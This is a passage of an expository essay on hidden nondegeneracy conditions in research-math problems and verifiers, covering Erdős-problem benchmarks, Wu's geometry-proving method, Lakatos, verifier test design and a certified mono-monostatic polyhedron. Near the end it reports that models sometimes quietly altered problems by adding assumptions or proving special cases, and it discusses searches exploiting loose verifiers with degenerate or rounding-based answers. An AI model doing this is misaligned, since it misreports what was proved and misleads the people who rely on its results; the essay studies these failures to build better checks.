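Almost four out of five correct answers solved a problem Erdős hadn't meant to ask. The team found existing solutions in the literature for nine of the remaining 13 problems, which left four answers that seemed new.

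Some of the 50 came from errors or omissions in the problem text, either on the website or in Erdős's own papers. More often, Aletheia chose the wrong meaning of a technical term because the team hadn't given it the conventions explained on Bloom's site. Those conventions worked like hidden conditions, since the graders applied them but the prompt didn't state them. Adding the definitions to the prompt might have reduced the number a lot.

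A literal answer can also be hard to recognise as such. Problem #75 is about the chromatic number of a graph, which is the number of colours needed so that no two neighbours share one. Erdős asked for a graph that needs ℵ₁ colours, where ℵ₁ is the smallest uncountable infinity, but in which every large finite piece contains many vertices with no edges between them. The problem as worded isn't trivial, and Aletheia solved it correctly by reducing it to a published theorem of Chris Lambie-Hanson. Outside experts then told the team that the intended problem also requires the graph to have only ℵ₁ vertices. Bloom's website had copied the problem accurately from a 1995 paper in which Erdős himself had misstated it.

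A stronger version, which requires an independent set containing a fixed fraction of the vertices in each finite piece, shows why the number of vertices matters. Take a huge ordered set, let the graph's vertices be the pairs (x, y) with x < y, and join (x, y) to (y, z). In any finite piece, toss a coin for each element and keep the pairs whose x landed heads and whose y landed tails. No two of these are joined, since the shared element would have to be both heads and tails. Each pair is kept with probability 1/4, so some outcome keeps at least a quarter of them. This works however large the ordered set is, so we can make it large enough for the graph to need ℵ₁ colours (the repaired proof assumes the continuum hypothesis). But then the graph has more than ℵ₁ vertices. The condition on the number of vertices therefore excludes objects that are too big, unlike most nondegeneracy conditions,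 which exclude objects that are too small.

### A zero on the diagonal

A literal reading can also lead a checker to reject a proof that experts accept. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested an AI checker that expands every step of an English proof and lists the facts that step depends on. The checker rejected all 10 invalid proofs in the test set but accepted only 8 of the 11 valid ones.

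Two of the three mistaken rejections were of proofs for the same problem, which involved a positive semidefinite matrix K, meaning that xᵀKx is at least 0 for every vector x. The diagonal entries of K can't be negative, but they can be 0, as in the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). The proofs needed to invert entries one by one, which fails when an entry is 0. Experts had accepted the proofs because K came from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two data points are. Kernels used in practice have positive diagonals, so the experts had excluded the zero case without writing it down.

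In the other mistaken rejection, the proof relied on a convention that certain groups are linear, meaning we can represent them by matrices. When Sun added this assumption and a sketch of the reference solution, the checker accepted the proof. The sketch would have helped too, so it isn't clear how much the assumption contributed.

This small sample doesn't show that strict reading makes a checker better overall. A simpler checker that went through the proofs sentence by sentence also classified 18 of the 21 correctly, but its errors were rejecting two valid proofs and accepting an invalid one. Still, the semidefinite case is informative because the checker was right about the mathematics. A Lean version of the proof would fail at the same step. Lean would accept the reciprocal of a zero entry, but cancelling that entry would require a proof that it isn't 0.

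### Literal or charitable?

The best argument for a literal reading is that everyone can apply it. A charitable reader has to guess what the poser meant, and after seeing an easy solution may be tempted to decide that it can't have been the intended one. Experts disagree even on simpler matters. When five mathematicians graded one of Aletheia's proofs, four accepted it and the fifth rejected it because a step wasn't rigorous enough, and they still disagreed after discussing it.

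Under a literal reading alone, Aletheia would have had 63 correct solutions instead of 13. Most of the extra 50 would have been worthless as answers to Erdős's questions, and the experts needed a lot of time to find that out. Formal verification doesn't help with checking the literature or the intended meaning, the work that Feng and colleagues describe as the most arduous part of their study.

The sensible compromise is to read the problem charitably when choosing the formal statement, then read that statement literally when grading answers. Adamczewski and Bloom did this. Where a problem contained several candidate questions, Bloom picked the one that best captured its spirit, usually the hardest. They then graded answers only against the Lean statement. Adamczewski's earlier benchmark of 492 conjectures about integer sequences used automatic formalisations unchanged, and the announcement,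 *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, asks readers to check them before relying on the results.

The first results of FrontierMath Erdős suggest that the review worked. Five AI models attempted each of the 68 conjectures once, and only two of the 340 attempts counted as successes, at a cost of $218 and $247. If a Lean statement had lacked a condition like "no three on a line", several models would probably have found the degenerate answer within minutes. The low success rate is therefore good evidence against crude omissions, but weaker evidence against subtle errors, such as using the wrong kind of density. Epoch AI lists 17 of the conjectures as solved by 29 October 2026. A disproof by an unexpectedly simple example would be the first place to look for a faulty statement.

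A solver who exposes a faulty statement has done something useful, though not what the score is supposed to measure. In the discussion of #124, Joseph Myers suggested running AI systems on the whole Formal Conjectures library and reporting the successes, the failures, and the statements that turned out to be wrongly formalised. Reporting the third group separately avoids having to call a degenerate answer either a breakthrough or a mistake.

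Proof checkers could do something similar. For the semidefinite matrix, reporting "valid if every diagonal entry is positive" would have been more useful than accepting or rejecting the proof.

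## Deriving the missing conditions from a proof

A verdict such as "valid if every diagonal entry is positive" contains the condition that the problem left out. Programs that prove geometry theorems have produced such verdicts since the late 1970s. The user enters a theorem without nondegeneracy conditions, and the program returns a proof and a list of conditions under which the proof works.

The best-known way to derive missing conditions from a proof comes from the Chinese topologist Wu Wen-tsün. In *Selected Works of Wen-Tsun Wu*, Wu (2008) recalls that he spent part of the Cultural Revolution working alongside labourers at a computer manufacturer, and that the power of the machines made him think of using them for mathematics. His method is still in use, and quantum versions now exist, including the one in *Proving olympiad geometry theorems on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026).

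### Wu's method

The method turns a geometry theorem into a question about polynomials:

1. Give every point coordinates. Call the ones that can be chosen freely u₁, u₂, … and the ones that the construction then determines x₁, x₂, ….
2. Write each hypothesis as a polynomial equal to 0, and the conclusion as g = 0.
3. Combine the hypotheses into a triangular system f₁, …, fᵣ. Apart from the u's, f₁ contains only x₁, f₂ contains only x₁ and x₂, and so on.
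4. Divide g by fᵣ to eliminate xᵣ, divide the remainder by the next equation up to eliminate the next x, and continue to f₁.

Ordinary polynomial division divides by the leading coefficient of each f, the factor in front of the highest power of its newest x. Here that factor is an expression like u₁ + u₂, which could be 0. Pseudo-division avoids this by multiplying g by a power of the leading coefficient. For example, to reduce x² by ux − 1, we multiply x² by u² and get u²x² = (ux + 1)(ux − 1) + 1, so the remainder is 1.

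Let d₁, …, dᵣ be the leading coefficients and R the final remainder. The divisions add up to a single identity, in which the exponents s₁, …, sᵣ count how often each coefficient was needed:

d₁^s₁ · … · dᵣ^sᵣ · g = A₁f₁ + … + Aᵣfᵣ + R

Suppose R is 0. Wherever the hypotheses hold, all the f's are 0, so the left side is 0. Then either g is 0, which is the conclusion, or one of the d's is 0. The theorem is therefore true whenever d₁, …, dᵣ are all nonzero, and these are the conditions the program prints.

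### The diagonals of a parallelogram

Elias (2006), in *Automated Geometric Theorem Proving*, applies the method to the theorem that the diagonals of a parallelogram bisect each other. Put the corners at A = (0, 0), B = (u₁, 0), C = (u₂, u₃) and D = (x₁, x₂), with D opposite A. The diagonals AD and BC meet at O = (x₃, x₄). There are four hypotheses:

- CD is parallel to AB: x₂ − u₃ = 0
- BD is parallel to AC: (x₁ − u₁)u₃ − x₂u₂ = 0
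- O is on AD: x₄x₁ − x₃u₃ = 0 (using x₂ = u₃)
- O is on BC: x₄(u₂ − u₁) − (x₃ − u₁)u₃ = 0

For the diagonal AD, the conclusion is that O is equally far from A and D, which simplifies to g = x₁² − 2x₁x₃ − 2x₂x₄ + x₂² = 0. A similar equation covers BC. Nothing so far requires A, B and C to form a nondegenerate triangle.

Elias's program turns the hypotheses into a triangular system, which looks like this after factoring:

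```text
f1 = u3 · (x1 − u1 − u2)
f2 = x2 − u3
f3 = u1 · u3² · (2·x3 − u1 − u2)
f4 = u1 · u3³ · (u1 + u2) · (2·x4 − u3)
```

Setting each bracket that contains an x to 0 gives the expected answer, D = (u₁ + u₂, u₃) with O the midpoint of AD. But if the factor in front of such a bracket is 0, the equation holds for any value of the bracket, and the point can move.

Now we can reduce g. Leaving out the factors that accumulate in front, the remainders are:

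- after f₄: x₁² − 2x₁x₃ + x₂² − u₃x₂
- after f₃: x₁² − (u₁ + u₂)x₁ + x₂² − u₃x₂
- after f₂: x₁² − (u₁ + u₂)x₁
- after f₁: 0

With the factors put back, 4u₁²u₃⁶(u₁ + u₂) · g is a combination of the f's, and hence of the hypotheses. This gives three conditions.

| Condition | In words | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| u₃ ≠ 0 | C is not on the horizontal line through A | all four corners lie on one line, and O can be anywhere on it |
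| u₁ ≠ 0 | A and B are different points | C and D coincide, so both diagonals are the same segment and O can be anywhere along its line |
| u₁ + u₂ ≠ 0 | the diagonal AD is not perpendicular to AB | nothing, O is still the midpoint |

A human reader takes "parallelogram" to imply the first two conditions. The third excludes some valid parallelograms, such as the one with A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0), C = (−1, 1) and D = (0, 1), whose diagonals bisect each other at (0, ½).

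The third condition appears because the program solved for x₄ using the equation for AD, where the coefficient of x₄ is x₁ = u₁ + u₂. We can avoid this condition by subtracting the equation for BC from the equation for AD, which eliminates x₃ and leaves x₄(x₁ − u₂ + u₁) = u₁u₃. Since x₁ = u₁ + u₂, this becomes 2u₁x₄ = u₁u₃, so x₄ is half of u₃, and the equation for AD then makes x₃ half of x₁. This proof needs only u₁ ≠ 0 and u₃ ≠ 0. In algebraic terms, u₁u₃ · g is already a combination of the hypotheses.

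### Lists that are too long or too short

Unneeded conditions are common. Elias also proves that the three altitudes of a triangle meet at a point, and the printed conditions exclude a right angle at two of the three corners, even though the altitudes of a right triangle meet at the right-angled corner. The conditions allow a right angle at the third corner because the exclusions come from Elias putting the side between the other two corners on the x-axis.

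*Formalization and Implementation of Algebraic Methods in Geometry* (Marić, Petrović and colleagues, 2012) describes a similar case. Simson's theorem states that if you drop perpendiculars from a point on the circumcircle of triangle ABC to the three sides, their feet lie on a line. One of the six conditions from Wu's method, u₃ ≠ u₁, excludes triangles with a right angle at B. Marić and colleagues therefore placed C on the perpendicular to AB through B and ran the proof again. It succeeded, so the theorem holds for those triangles too.

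A good general way to test a doubtful condition is to replace its "≠" with "=", add the resulting equation to the hypotheses, and try to prove the theorem again. If the proof succeeds, the condition is unnecessary. If it fails, the condition may still be unnecessary. The method treats the coordinates as complex numbers, which makes the algebra much easier, but some theorems are true for real points and false for complex ones, so it can't prove them.

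The conditions also need to be translated back into geometry. OpenGeoProver, a program by Marić and colleagues, takes the points whose coordinates occur in a condition and tries relations among them, such as three points being collinear or two lines being perpendicular, looking for one with the same polynomial. When a condition matches no relation on its list, the user is left with only the polynomial, which can be long. For Pappus's theorem, about six points on two lines, Elias left out the triangular system because it was too large to print.

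The list of conditions derived from a proof can also be too short. Marić and colleagues discuss the theorem that the segment joining the midpoints of two sides of a triangle is parallel to the third side, BC. Every leading coefficient in the proof is 2, which is never zero, so the proof gives no cases to exclude. But the equation for "parallel" also holds when a segment shrinks to a point. If B = C, the algebra still works, but the theorem makes no sense because BC has no direction. The condition B ≠ C comes from the meaning of "parallel", and no division step depends on it.

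A different kind of condition is missing from the theorem about Steiner points. If you build an equilateral triangle outwards on each side of ABC and join each new corner to the opposite corner of ABC, the three lines meet at a point. But equal side lengths don't determine which way a triangle points, and if one points inwards while the other two point outwards, the lines generally don't meet. Elias reports that Wu's method fails on the theorem as usually worded and succeeds once a person adds the missing condition. The failed proof is a useful warning, but it doesn't identify that condition, because "outwards" requires an inequality such as "this is greater than 0" and the method only produces conditions of the form "this is not 0".

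*Automated Generation of Geometric Theorems from Images of Diagrams* (2014) warns that some of the conditions a prover outputs have nothing to do with degeneracy. The list is best treated as a draft, because copying all of it into a problem statement would guarantee a true theorem but rule out ordinary cases.

### Writing "not equal" as an equation

The conditions can go into the theorem itself, even if the statement can contain only equations. A number a is nonzero exactly when some number z satisfies az = 1. If a is not 0, z = 1/a works. If a is 0, az is 0 for every z.

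For the parallelogram, one extra hypothesis, zu₁u₃ = 1, covers both needed conditions. The product u₁u₃ · g is a combination of the original hypotheses. Multiplying it by z gives g wherever the new hypothesis holds, so the theorem now has no exceptions.

Elias uses the same trick to test a conclusion. Adding yg = 1 to the hypotheses means assuming the conclusion fails, and a computer algebra system can then check whether the equations still have a solution. With the original four hypotheses, they have solutions because of the collapsed parallelograms, but adding zu₁u₃ = 1 leaves none.

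In a construction problem, the solver can be required to submit a z for each pair or triple of points along with the object, and the verifier checks that az = 1. For a pair that must be different, a is the squared distance between the points. For a triple that must not be on a line, a is the determinant that gives twice the signed area of the triangle. A single z for the product of all the determinants would be enough in theory, but with dozens of points that product has thousands of factors and could easily underflow to 0 in floating-point arithmetic.

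If the object has collapsed, so that a is exactly 0, then az is 0 instead of 1, and no sensible tolerance will hide the difference. The verifier therefore needs no minimum value for a, but it does need exact arithmetic. In double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 comes out as 2⁻⁵⁴ instead of 0, so a solver could submit z = 2⁵⁴ and get a product of exactly 1. Limiting the size of z to 10⁶ would block this, but it would also reject every a smaller than 10⁻⁶, which brings back the hidden condition.

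The trick also does not exclude the clustered polygons that passed the first verifier for Erdős's question. Their vertices are distinct, so a valid z exists for every pair. It saves the verifier little work, since the verifier has to compute a anyway and could just compare it with 0. But it does make the condition part of the problem, in the same form as everything else, so a solver who ignores it has an incomplete answer.

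For real numbers, "a is positive" can similarly be written as az² = 1. This could express "outwards" in the Steiner theorem or "positive side length" in a packing problem. It doesn't help Wu's method, because over the complex numbers, where every nonzero number has a square root, az² = 1 means only that a is not 0.

### Monsters and hidden lemmas

In *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), the philosopher Imre Lakatos examines what mathematicians do when an odd object contradicts a theorem. The book is a classroom dialogue about Euler's formula for polyhedra, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. One counterexample is a cube with a cube-shaped cavity inside it. It has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces, so V − E + F = 4.

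One response is to say that the hollow cube isn't really a polyhedron and change the definition to exclude it. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. Another response is to restrict the theorem to a class that seems safe, such as convex polyhedra. He calls this exception-barring, and it excludes many polyhedra for which the formula is true.

The response he prefers starts from the proof. The proof in the dialogue removes one face and stretches the rest of the surface flat. This can't be done with the hollow cube, whose surface consists of two separate pieces. So the proof relied on a hidden lemma, that the surface can be flattened once a face is gone. The remedy is to write this lemma into the theorem as a condition. (The class then finds further hidden lemmas and has to repeat the exercise.)

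Wu's method does much the same thing mechanically. Each division step relies on a leading coefficient being nonzero, and the program adds that assumption to the theorem. The unneeded conditions also have a counterpart in the book, where Lakatos distinguishes counterexamples to a step of the proof from counterexamples to the theorem. A parallelogram with AD perpendicular to AB is a counterexample only to a step, so it is a reason to find a better proof, like the one that subtracts the two equations, instead of narrowing the theorem.

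Suppose a search returns 16 points piled on three spots, and the programmer patches the verifier to reject that configuration but leaves the problem statement unchanged. This looks like monster-barring, because the programmer is reacting to one embarrassing object and nobody has shown that the next one won't be just as bad. A condition taken from a proof comes with a reason, and the proof covers every case the condition doesn't exclude.

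But the comparison is unfair to the programmer in one respect. Lakatos's monster-barrers are protecting a claim from refutation, whereas a collapsed set of points refutes nothing. It is a worthless answer to a badly specified question, and rejecting it usually brings the accepted objects closer to the intended ones. The comparison also overlooks a fault in what the programmer does. The students in the dialogue announce their new definitions, and the others attack them, but a reader who sees only the problem statement can't object to a check in the code. Hiding the check is a separate fault from patching the problem, and it is easier to fix because the programmer can immediately add "the points are distinct" to the statement.

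### Before there is a proof

Wu's method can't supply the conditions for an open construction search, because there is no proof to take them from. The triangular system depends only on the hypotheses, so in principle one could compute it first and look for collapsed families. But a family counts as degenerate when it restricts the free coordinates, so one would have to know which coordinates are free. The equations for eight touching cylinders outnumber the unknowns, so there may be no free coordinates. And if somebody could put those equations in triangular form, that would solve much of the problem, and the search might be unnecessary.

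Degenerate cases also matter much more in a search than in theorem proving, because a search doesn't pick objects at random and will find collapsed ones if they score well. *Quantum automated theorem proving* (2026) describes the parameter values that Wu's method excludes as "geometrically insignificant". That is reasonable for a theorem about parallelograms, since a parallelogram drawn at random will almost never be flat.

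Without a proof, someone has to guess which conditions are missing. *VeriGeo* (Duan, Liu and Xia, 2026) leaves part of this guessing to a language model. It generates geometry problems and converts the constraints into equations, including one for collinearity that also holds when two of the three points coincide. It solves the equations to confirm that the figure can exist, then uses a language model to look for contradictions and missing cases. This approach is more flexible than Wu's method and works without a theorem, but the list may be incomplete even if the model finds nothing missing.

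When part of a search rests on a theorem, its proof is worth reading for conditions before the search begins. The proof of the kissing-number criterion, for example, moves points along rays from the origin. This step fails for a point at the origin and gives two copies of a point the same sphere, so the two nondegeneracy conditions are that the points be nonzero and distinct.

In the whole-number-distance problem, by contrast, no step of any proof fails for points on a line. Mathematicians exclude such points only because they make the question too easy, so the person who poses the problem has to state the condition.

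## Writing and testing the statement and the verifier together

A problem writer can put a condition such as "no three on a line" in the statement, in the verifier or in both.

| Where the condition is | Best case | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Statement only | a person or a proof checker judges the answer, or no program can test the condition | a search that selects by score ignores it |
| Verifier only | one team is exploring and often changes its checks | outsiders break a rule they never saw, and the published claim omits it |
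| Both | outsiders submit answers or cite the results | there are two versions to maintain |

Putting a condition only in the statement is enough when the checker works from the statement itself, as Comparator does with a Lean conjecture. A condition like "the algorithm gives the right answer for every knot" can go only in the statement, because a program can test only finitely many knots.

Enforcing the condition only in the verifier is quick, and it does no harm while only the team uses the code. But the team can easily forget to add the condition to the problem statement when it writes up the results, because the search works even when the statement omits it.

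Putting the condition in both the statement and the verifier takes an extra sentence and an extra line of code. The two versions can end up differing, for example if somebody corrects the text and forgets the program. But a reader can notice this by comparing them, which is impossible when only one version exists. For a problem that outsiders will solve or cite, including the condition in both is the best default.

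### Sorting the conditions

The statement needs to include only those conditions from the verifier that, when deleted, change the answer or make the problem trivial.

A problem about cable cars shows how this works. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ComBench*, adapted it from the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad for their benchmark of 100 olympiad problems in combinatorics. There are 1,089 stations on a mountain, all at different altitudes. Two companies each run 1,056 cable cars, and each car goes from one station to a higher one. Within a company, no two cars start at the same station, no two finish at the same station, and a car that starts higher also finishes higher. The solver has to arrange the cars so that the two companies never link the same pair of stations. (A link can use several cars of one company in a row.)

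With the stations numbered from the bottom up, company A can run a car from each station to the next, except from every 33rd station, and company B can run one from each station to the station 33 places higher. This gives each company 1,056 cars, and 1,057 is impossible.

Without the rule that a company's cars start at different stations, company A can run a car from station 1 to each station above station 2, and company B can run one from station 2 to each of the same stations. All of A's links start at station 1 and all of B's start at station 2, so the companies have no linked pair in common. Each company has 1,087 cars, 31 more than the true maximum, so the rule belongs in both the statement and the verifier.

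Zhang and colleagues put the rule in both the statement and the verifier. Their code also relies on the rule later, because the code stores the cars in a Python dictionary with one entry per starting station. Without the rule, the dictionary would keep only one of the 1,087 cars from station 1.

Unlike a nondegeneracy condition, a numerical guard would be unnecessary on a computer with perfect arithmetic and unlimited time. It belongs in the code, and anyone reporting the result should disclose it.

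A format rule, such as "give a Python expression for a pair of sets", belongs in the submission instructions, which Balunović and colleagues keep separate from the mathematical statement. If their parser can't read an answer, the model gets an explanation and up to two more attempts. This feedback raised o3-mini's accuracy by 15%. Without it, the benchmark would have recorded many formatting mistakes as mathematical failures.

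### Numbers and formats that do two jobs

Some checks are harder to sort. Suppose the task is to place 30 distinct points in the plane so that as many pairs as possible are between 0.999 and 1.001 apart. Three tight clumps of ten, at the corners of an equilateral triangle of side 1, give 300 such pairs. This is the maximum, because no four points in the plane can have all six distances in that range, and Turán's theorem then limits the number of pairs to 300.

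Exact arithmetic doesn't prevent the clumps, because the tolerance is part of the problem. A programmer who finds this solution too easy might add a minimum distance of 0.01 to the code. If two points are about 1 apart, the points at the right distance from both lie in two regions, each about 0.004 across, so the new rule allows at most one point in each region. Only three groups of ten can reach 300 pairs, and the rule excludes them, so the maximum is now below 300.

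The minimum distance of 0.01 is therefore part of the mathematics and belongs in both places. But the code also has to allow for rounding when it tests this distance, and that allowance is a guard. It helps to keep the two numbers apart:

```python
from itertools import combinations
from math import dist

MIN_DIST = 0.01      # part of the problem, also in the statement
ROUNDING = 1e-12     # numerical guard, disclosed with the result

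def spaced(points):
    return all(dist(p, q) >= MIN_DIST - ROUNDING
               for p, q in combinations(points, 2))
```

If the question asked for pairs at distance exactly 1, and the verifier tested this exactly, the clumps would give no advantage. "Distinct" would then be enough in the statement, and any minimum distance in the code would be only a guard, though the same line of code can be part of the mathematics in another problem.

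A format rule can also exclude objects that the statement otherwise allows. Requiring whole-number coordinates, for example, excludes Perles's configuration of nine points and nine lines. Before treating a rule as only a matter of format, the poser should check that solvers can write every allowed object, or an equivalent one, in that format.

The answer format can also enforce a nondegeneracy condition. In the cable-car problem, the stations are the numbers 1 to 1,089, so no answer can put two stations at the same altitude. The answer must also consist of Python sets, so a car that appears twice counts once. This is very reliable because a solver can't write down the degenerate object. The condition should still be in the statement, since a reader of the theorem won't see the format.

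### From the statement to the code

Half of the ComBench problems ask for an explicit object. Zhang and colleagues prepared these in three stages:

1. People choose the kind of object to ask for and supply an example. A language model drafts the instruction to the solver, puts the example into the required format and lists the checks that the verifier needs. People then review whether the instruction still matches the original problem.
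2. A language model writes the verifier. An audit, again with the help of a language model, compares the original problem, the instruction, the example, the list of checks and the code.
3. The example goes through the verifier by the same route as a real submission. If it passes, a person checks whether the verifier is strict enough and covers everything.

The audit sends each fault back to the stage that caused it. If the instruction weakens or distorts the original problem, the record returns to the first stage. If the instruction is fine but the code misses a condition or tests the wrong one, only the code goes back. This is a good defence against hidden conditions. Suppose the instruction omits the condition that the cars start at different stations. Adding the check to the code would stop the trivial answer, but the instruction would still be wrong, and ComBench's rules would require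 someone to rewrite it.

Balunović and colleagues keep the statement, the parameters and the verifier of each problem in one Python file, so the text and the code use the same value of n. The file also contains a function that generates new values. In the problem about an n × n matrix of rank at most 3, every matrix would satisfy the rank condition if n were 2, so the function starts at n = 6.

They also gave a language model the solution to each problem and checked that it could then produce an answer that passed. If the model still fails, the cause is probably an unclear instruction, a parser error or a hidden condition.

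The function printed in their appendix for the matrix problem would fail this test. It requires every diagonal entry to be 0 and then rejects the matrix if any entry is 0 or less, so no matrix can pass. The formula in the main text correctly exempts the diagonal from the second check. Since the team's unit tests run the official solution through the verifier, the code they actually used presumably does too.

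Programming contests have a similar problem with their test data. If the statement promises distinct points, a contestant's program may divide by the distance between two of them, and a test file with a repeated point would crash a correct program. *Judging Notes* (ICPC, 2025), the rules for judging at the International Collegiate Programming Contest, says that the statement gives the format and limits of all input and that the test cases are guaranteed to respect them. Organisers enforce such promises with input validators, small programs that check every test file against the statement, and the contest site Codeforces requires one for each problem. *Validators with testlib.h* (KAN, 2022) points out that even experienced problem setters make mistakes, and gives the 2007 World Finals as an example.

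Kattis' *Problem Package Format* (2023), a draft standard for storing contest problems, lets an author define a constant once and have the system insert it into both the statement and the validators. Changing a limit from 1,000 to 2,000 then updates both. This doesn't work for conditions expressed in words, so the statement can still say that the points are distinct when the validators don't check it. An author can also store wrong answers that the program judging contestants' answers must reject, and unusual correct ones that it must accept.

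ICPC's *Problem Package Format Specification* warns that software doesn't yet widely support the draft, and Kattis' *Directory structure* lists a newer version from September 2025. But the basic idea of sharing constants and storing test objects needs no special software.

### Test objects for one condition

A mathematical verifier needs at least three kinds of test object for each condition: one that breaks only that condition, a valid one that comes close to breaking it, and a known solution. For "n distinct points, no three on a line", a small set could look like this:

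| Points | Verdict | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (0, 0) | reject | there is no test for distinctness |
| (0, 0), (0, 0), (1, 5) | reject | the collinearity test skips equal points, and nothing else catches them |
| (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2), (1, 0) | reject | the code compares slopes and mishandles vertical lines |
| (0, 0), (1, 1), (3, 0), (2, 2) | reject | the code tests only points that are next to each other in the list |
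| (0, 0), (10⁹, 10⁹ + 1), (10⁹ − 1, 10⁹) | accept | rounding makes a thin triangle look flat |
| (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4), …, (19, 361) | accept | the verifier is too strict in some other way |

Twice the area of the thin triangle is 10⁹ · 10⁹ − (10⁹ + 1)(10⁹ − 1) = 1. In double precision both products round to 10¹⁸, so the computed area is 0 and the verifier rejects a valid set. The last row is a known solution for n = 20 whose points lie on the curve y = x², which no line meets more than twice.

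The function `general_position`, the earlier test for whole-number points, gets five of the six right. It accepts the first row, because it looks at triples and two points contain none. Adding a test for distinctness fixes this:

```python
def valid(points):
    return len(set(points)) == len(points) and general_position(points)
```

You can see whether the test set is good enough by deleting the verifier's checks one at a time. Each deletion should make at least one test give the wrong verdict. If no test does, either the check is redundant or the set lacks an object that breaks only that condition.

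Tests like these can't prove a verifier correct, and Balunović and colleagues admit that it is hard to cover all possible wrong solutions. When a search finds a new object that the verifier wrongly accepts, that object should go into the test set, so that the tests will catch any later change to the code that accepts it again.

### Testing the condition itself

When coordinates are whole numbers, a verifier can test the stated condition without a guard, as in `general_position`. Two of the problems that Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve are set on integer grids.

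One problem asks for as many points as possible from an n × n grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle. The code can avoid square roots by comparing squared distances, which are whole numbers. But the statement has to specify whether a flat triangle, one whose three points lie on a line, can count as isosceles. If it can't, a full row of the grid is allowed. If it can, even three neighbouring points in a row are forbidden, because the middle one is equally far from the other two. A program that compares only distances will count flat triangles with two equal distances as isosceles, whether or not the author meant it to. Nondegeneracy conditions usually make a problem harder, but requiring the forbidden triangles to be nondegenerate makes this one easier, because it forbids fewer sets.

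The other problem asks for as many points as possible from an n × n × n grid with no five on a sphere or a plane. Without the words "or a plane", any two rows of the grid would trivially give 2n valid points, because a sphere meets each row at most twice.

A single determinant tests both cases. For each of the five points, write down the row (x² + y² + z², x, y, z, 1). The determinant of the five rows is 0 exactly when there are numbers a, b, c, d and e, not all 0, such that

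a(x² + y² + z²) + bx + cy + dz + e = 0

at all five points. If a is not 0, this is the equation of a sphere, and if a is 0, it is the equation of a plane. (Five copies of one point would give a sphere of radius 0, but a test for distinctness rules that out.) On the grid the determinant is a whole number, so it is either 0 or at least 1 in absolute value. Even a floating-point calculation would be safe here if its error provably stayed below ½. In that case a threshold of ½ is a guard that excludes nothing.

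The next step up is to read submitted coordinates as exact fractions, which a verifier can do because every double-precision number is a whole number multiplied or divided by a power of 2. The matrix problem, for example, requires all off-diagonal entries to be positive. The printed function computes rank with NumPy's floating-point routine, which ignores very small contributions. Suppose a solver submits a 10 × 10 matrix with 1 in one off-diagonal position and 10⁻³⁰ in the other 89. All 90 entries are positive, and NumPy's default setting gives a rank of 1, so the matrix would pass. Row reduction with fractions would show that its true rank is 10.

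Some coordinates, such as √2, are not fractions. Interval arithmetic handles them by replacing each number with a lower and an upper bound, then rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up at every step. Suppose the points are (0, 0), (1, √2) and (√2, 2.001), so that twice the signed area of their triangle is 2.001 − √2 · √2. Since √2 lies between 1.41421356 and 1.41421357, this value lies between 0.00099997 and 0.00100001. The interval doesn't contain 0, so the points are certainly not on a line.

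If the third point is (√2, 2) instead, the three points do lie on a line. The interval now runs from −0.000000022 to 0.000000007. More digits would shrink it, but it would still contain 0, so interval arithmetic can't determine whether the points are collinear. Ordinary floating point gives the wrong answer, that they are not collinear, because it computes √2 · √2 as 2.0000000000000004. Exact arithmetic with numbers of the form a + b√2 gives the right answer.

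This makes interval arithmetic a good tool for nondegeneracy conditions, which mostly require some quantity not to be 0. A valid object will pass once the precision is high enough. A degenerate one will never pass, but it may never be clearly rejected either, so the verifier needs a third verdict, "undecided". Contest software has a similar third outcome. In the format described by Kattis, the judging program returns 42 for a correct answer and 43 for a wrong one, and any other code means that the program itself failed and staff should investigate. A mathematical verifier could likewise report undecided cases separately instead of counting them as failures.

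### A polyhedron and its certifier

*An Explicit Mono-Monostatic Polyhedron* (Schettini Gherardini, 2026) describes a project that needed almost all of these precautions. A mono-monostatic solid has just one stable and one unstable way to balance on a flat table. Mathematicians had proved that such polyhedra of uniform density exist, but apparently nobody had published one. Under Schettini Gherardini's direction, Anthropic's AI agent Claude constructed one with 56,946 faces and wrote a program to certify it.

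During a search for a polyhedron with far fewer faces, an optimiser reported a solution with 19 faces within seconds. The solution was actually an unbounded region with an Euler characteristic (V − E + F) of −15 instead of 2. The sanity checks didn't cover this case, and the floating-point program that counted the balance positions gave meaningless numbers for it. Any human reader would take "polyhedron" to mean a bounded solid here, but the search code had to test for boundedness.

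The certifier, a separate program, would have rejected the region. It treats the computer's numbers for the faces as exact fractions and checks that the vertices and edges form one closed surface with an Euler characteristic of 2. It also checks every vertex against every face, which takes about 6.5 billion comparisons. Using fractions for all of them would be slow, so it first uses floating point with a proven bound on the rounding error, and accepts the result only when the margin is thousands of times larger than that bound. This left 233 comparisons that needed exact arithmetic, and the whole run takes less than four minutes on a laptop.

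The exact centre of mass would be a fraction with an enormous number of digits, so the certifier computes a point provably within about 2 × 10⁻⁹³ of it, much as interval arithmetic would. It requires every quantity whose sign matters to be larger than 10⁻⁶⁰ in absolute value, so that the error in the centre can't change the sign. This numerical guard could in principle stop the program from certifying a valid polyhedron, but it made no difference here because the smallest such quantity was 7.2 × 10⁻²⁰.

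The first version of the certifier also approved the polyhedron, but it was not sound. Other instances of Claude, with instructions to refute the certificate, found three faults:

- An unreliable numerical filter could have let tens of thousands of edges skip the exact check.
- The program trusted unverified data about which parts of the surface were neighbours.
- Nothing guaranteed that results for the approximate centre of mass also held for the exact one.

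After the repairs, the certifier approved the polyhedron again. The original verdict had been right, but the program hadn't proved it.

This kind of hostile review takes little effort and is clearly worthwhile, though reviewers from the same model may share its blind spots. An, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe *QED*, an open-source system for writing proofs. They report that in their early attempts, a model often missed subtle flaws in proofs by the same model, even in a separate session. Their later design divides the checking into narrower tasks. With GPT-5.5 as both prover and verifier, it accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts agreed with all 17. This is encouraging, but with so few cases, the true share of wrong acceptances could still be as high as about 16%.

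An and colleagues also found that models sometimes changed the problem, for example by adding an assumption or proving only a special case. Their system therefore compares the problem in each proof with the original word by word. The same comparison would reveal a nondegeneracy condition that the solver added without permission.

### What to publish

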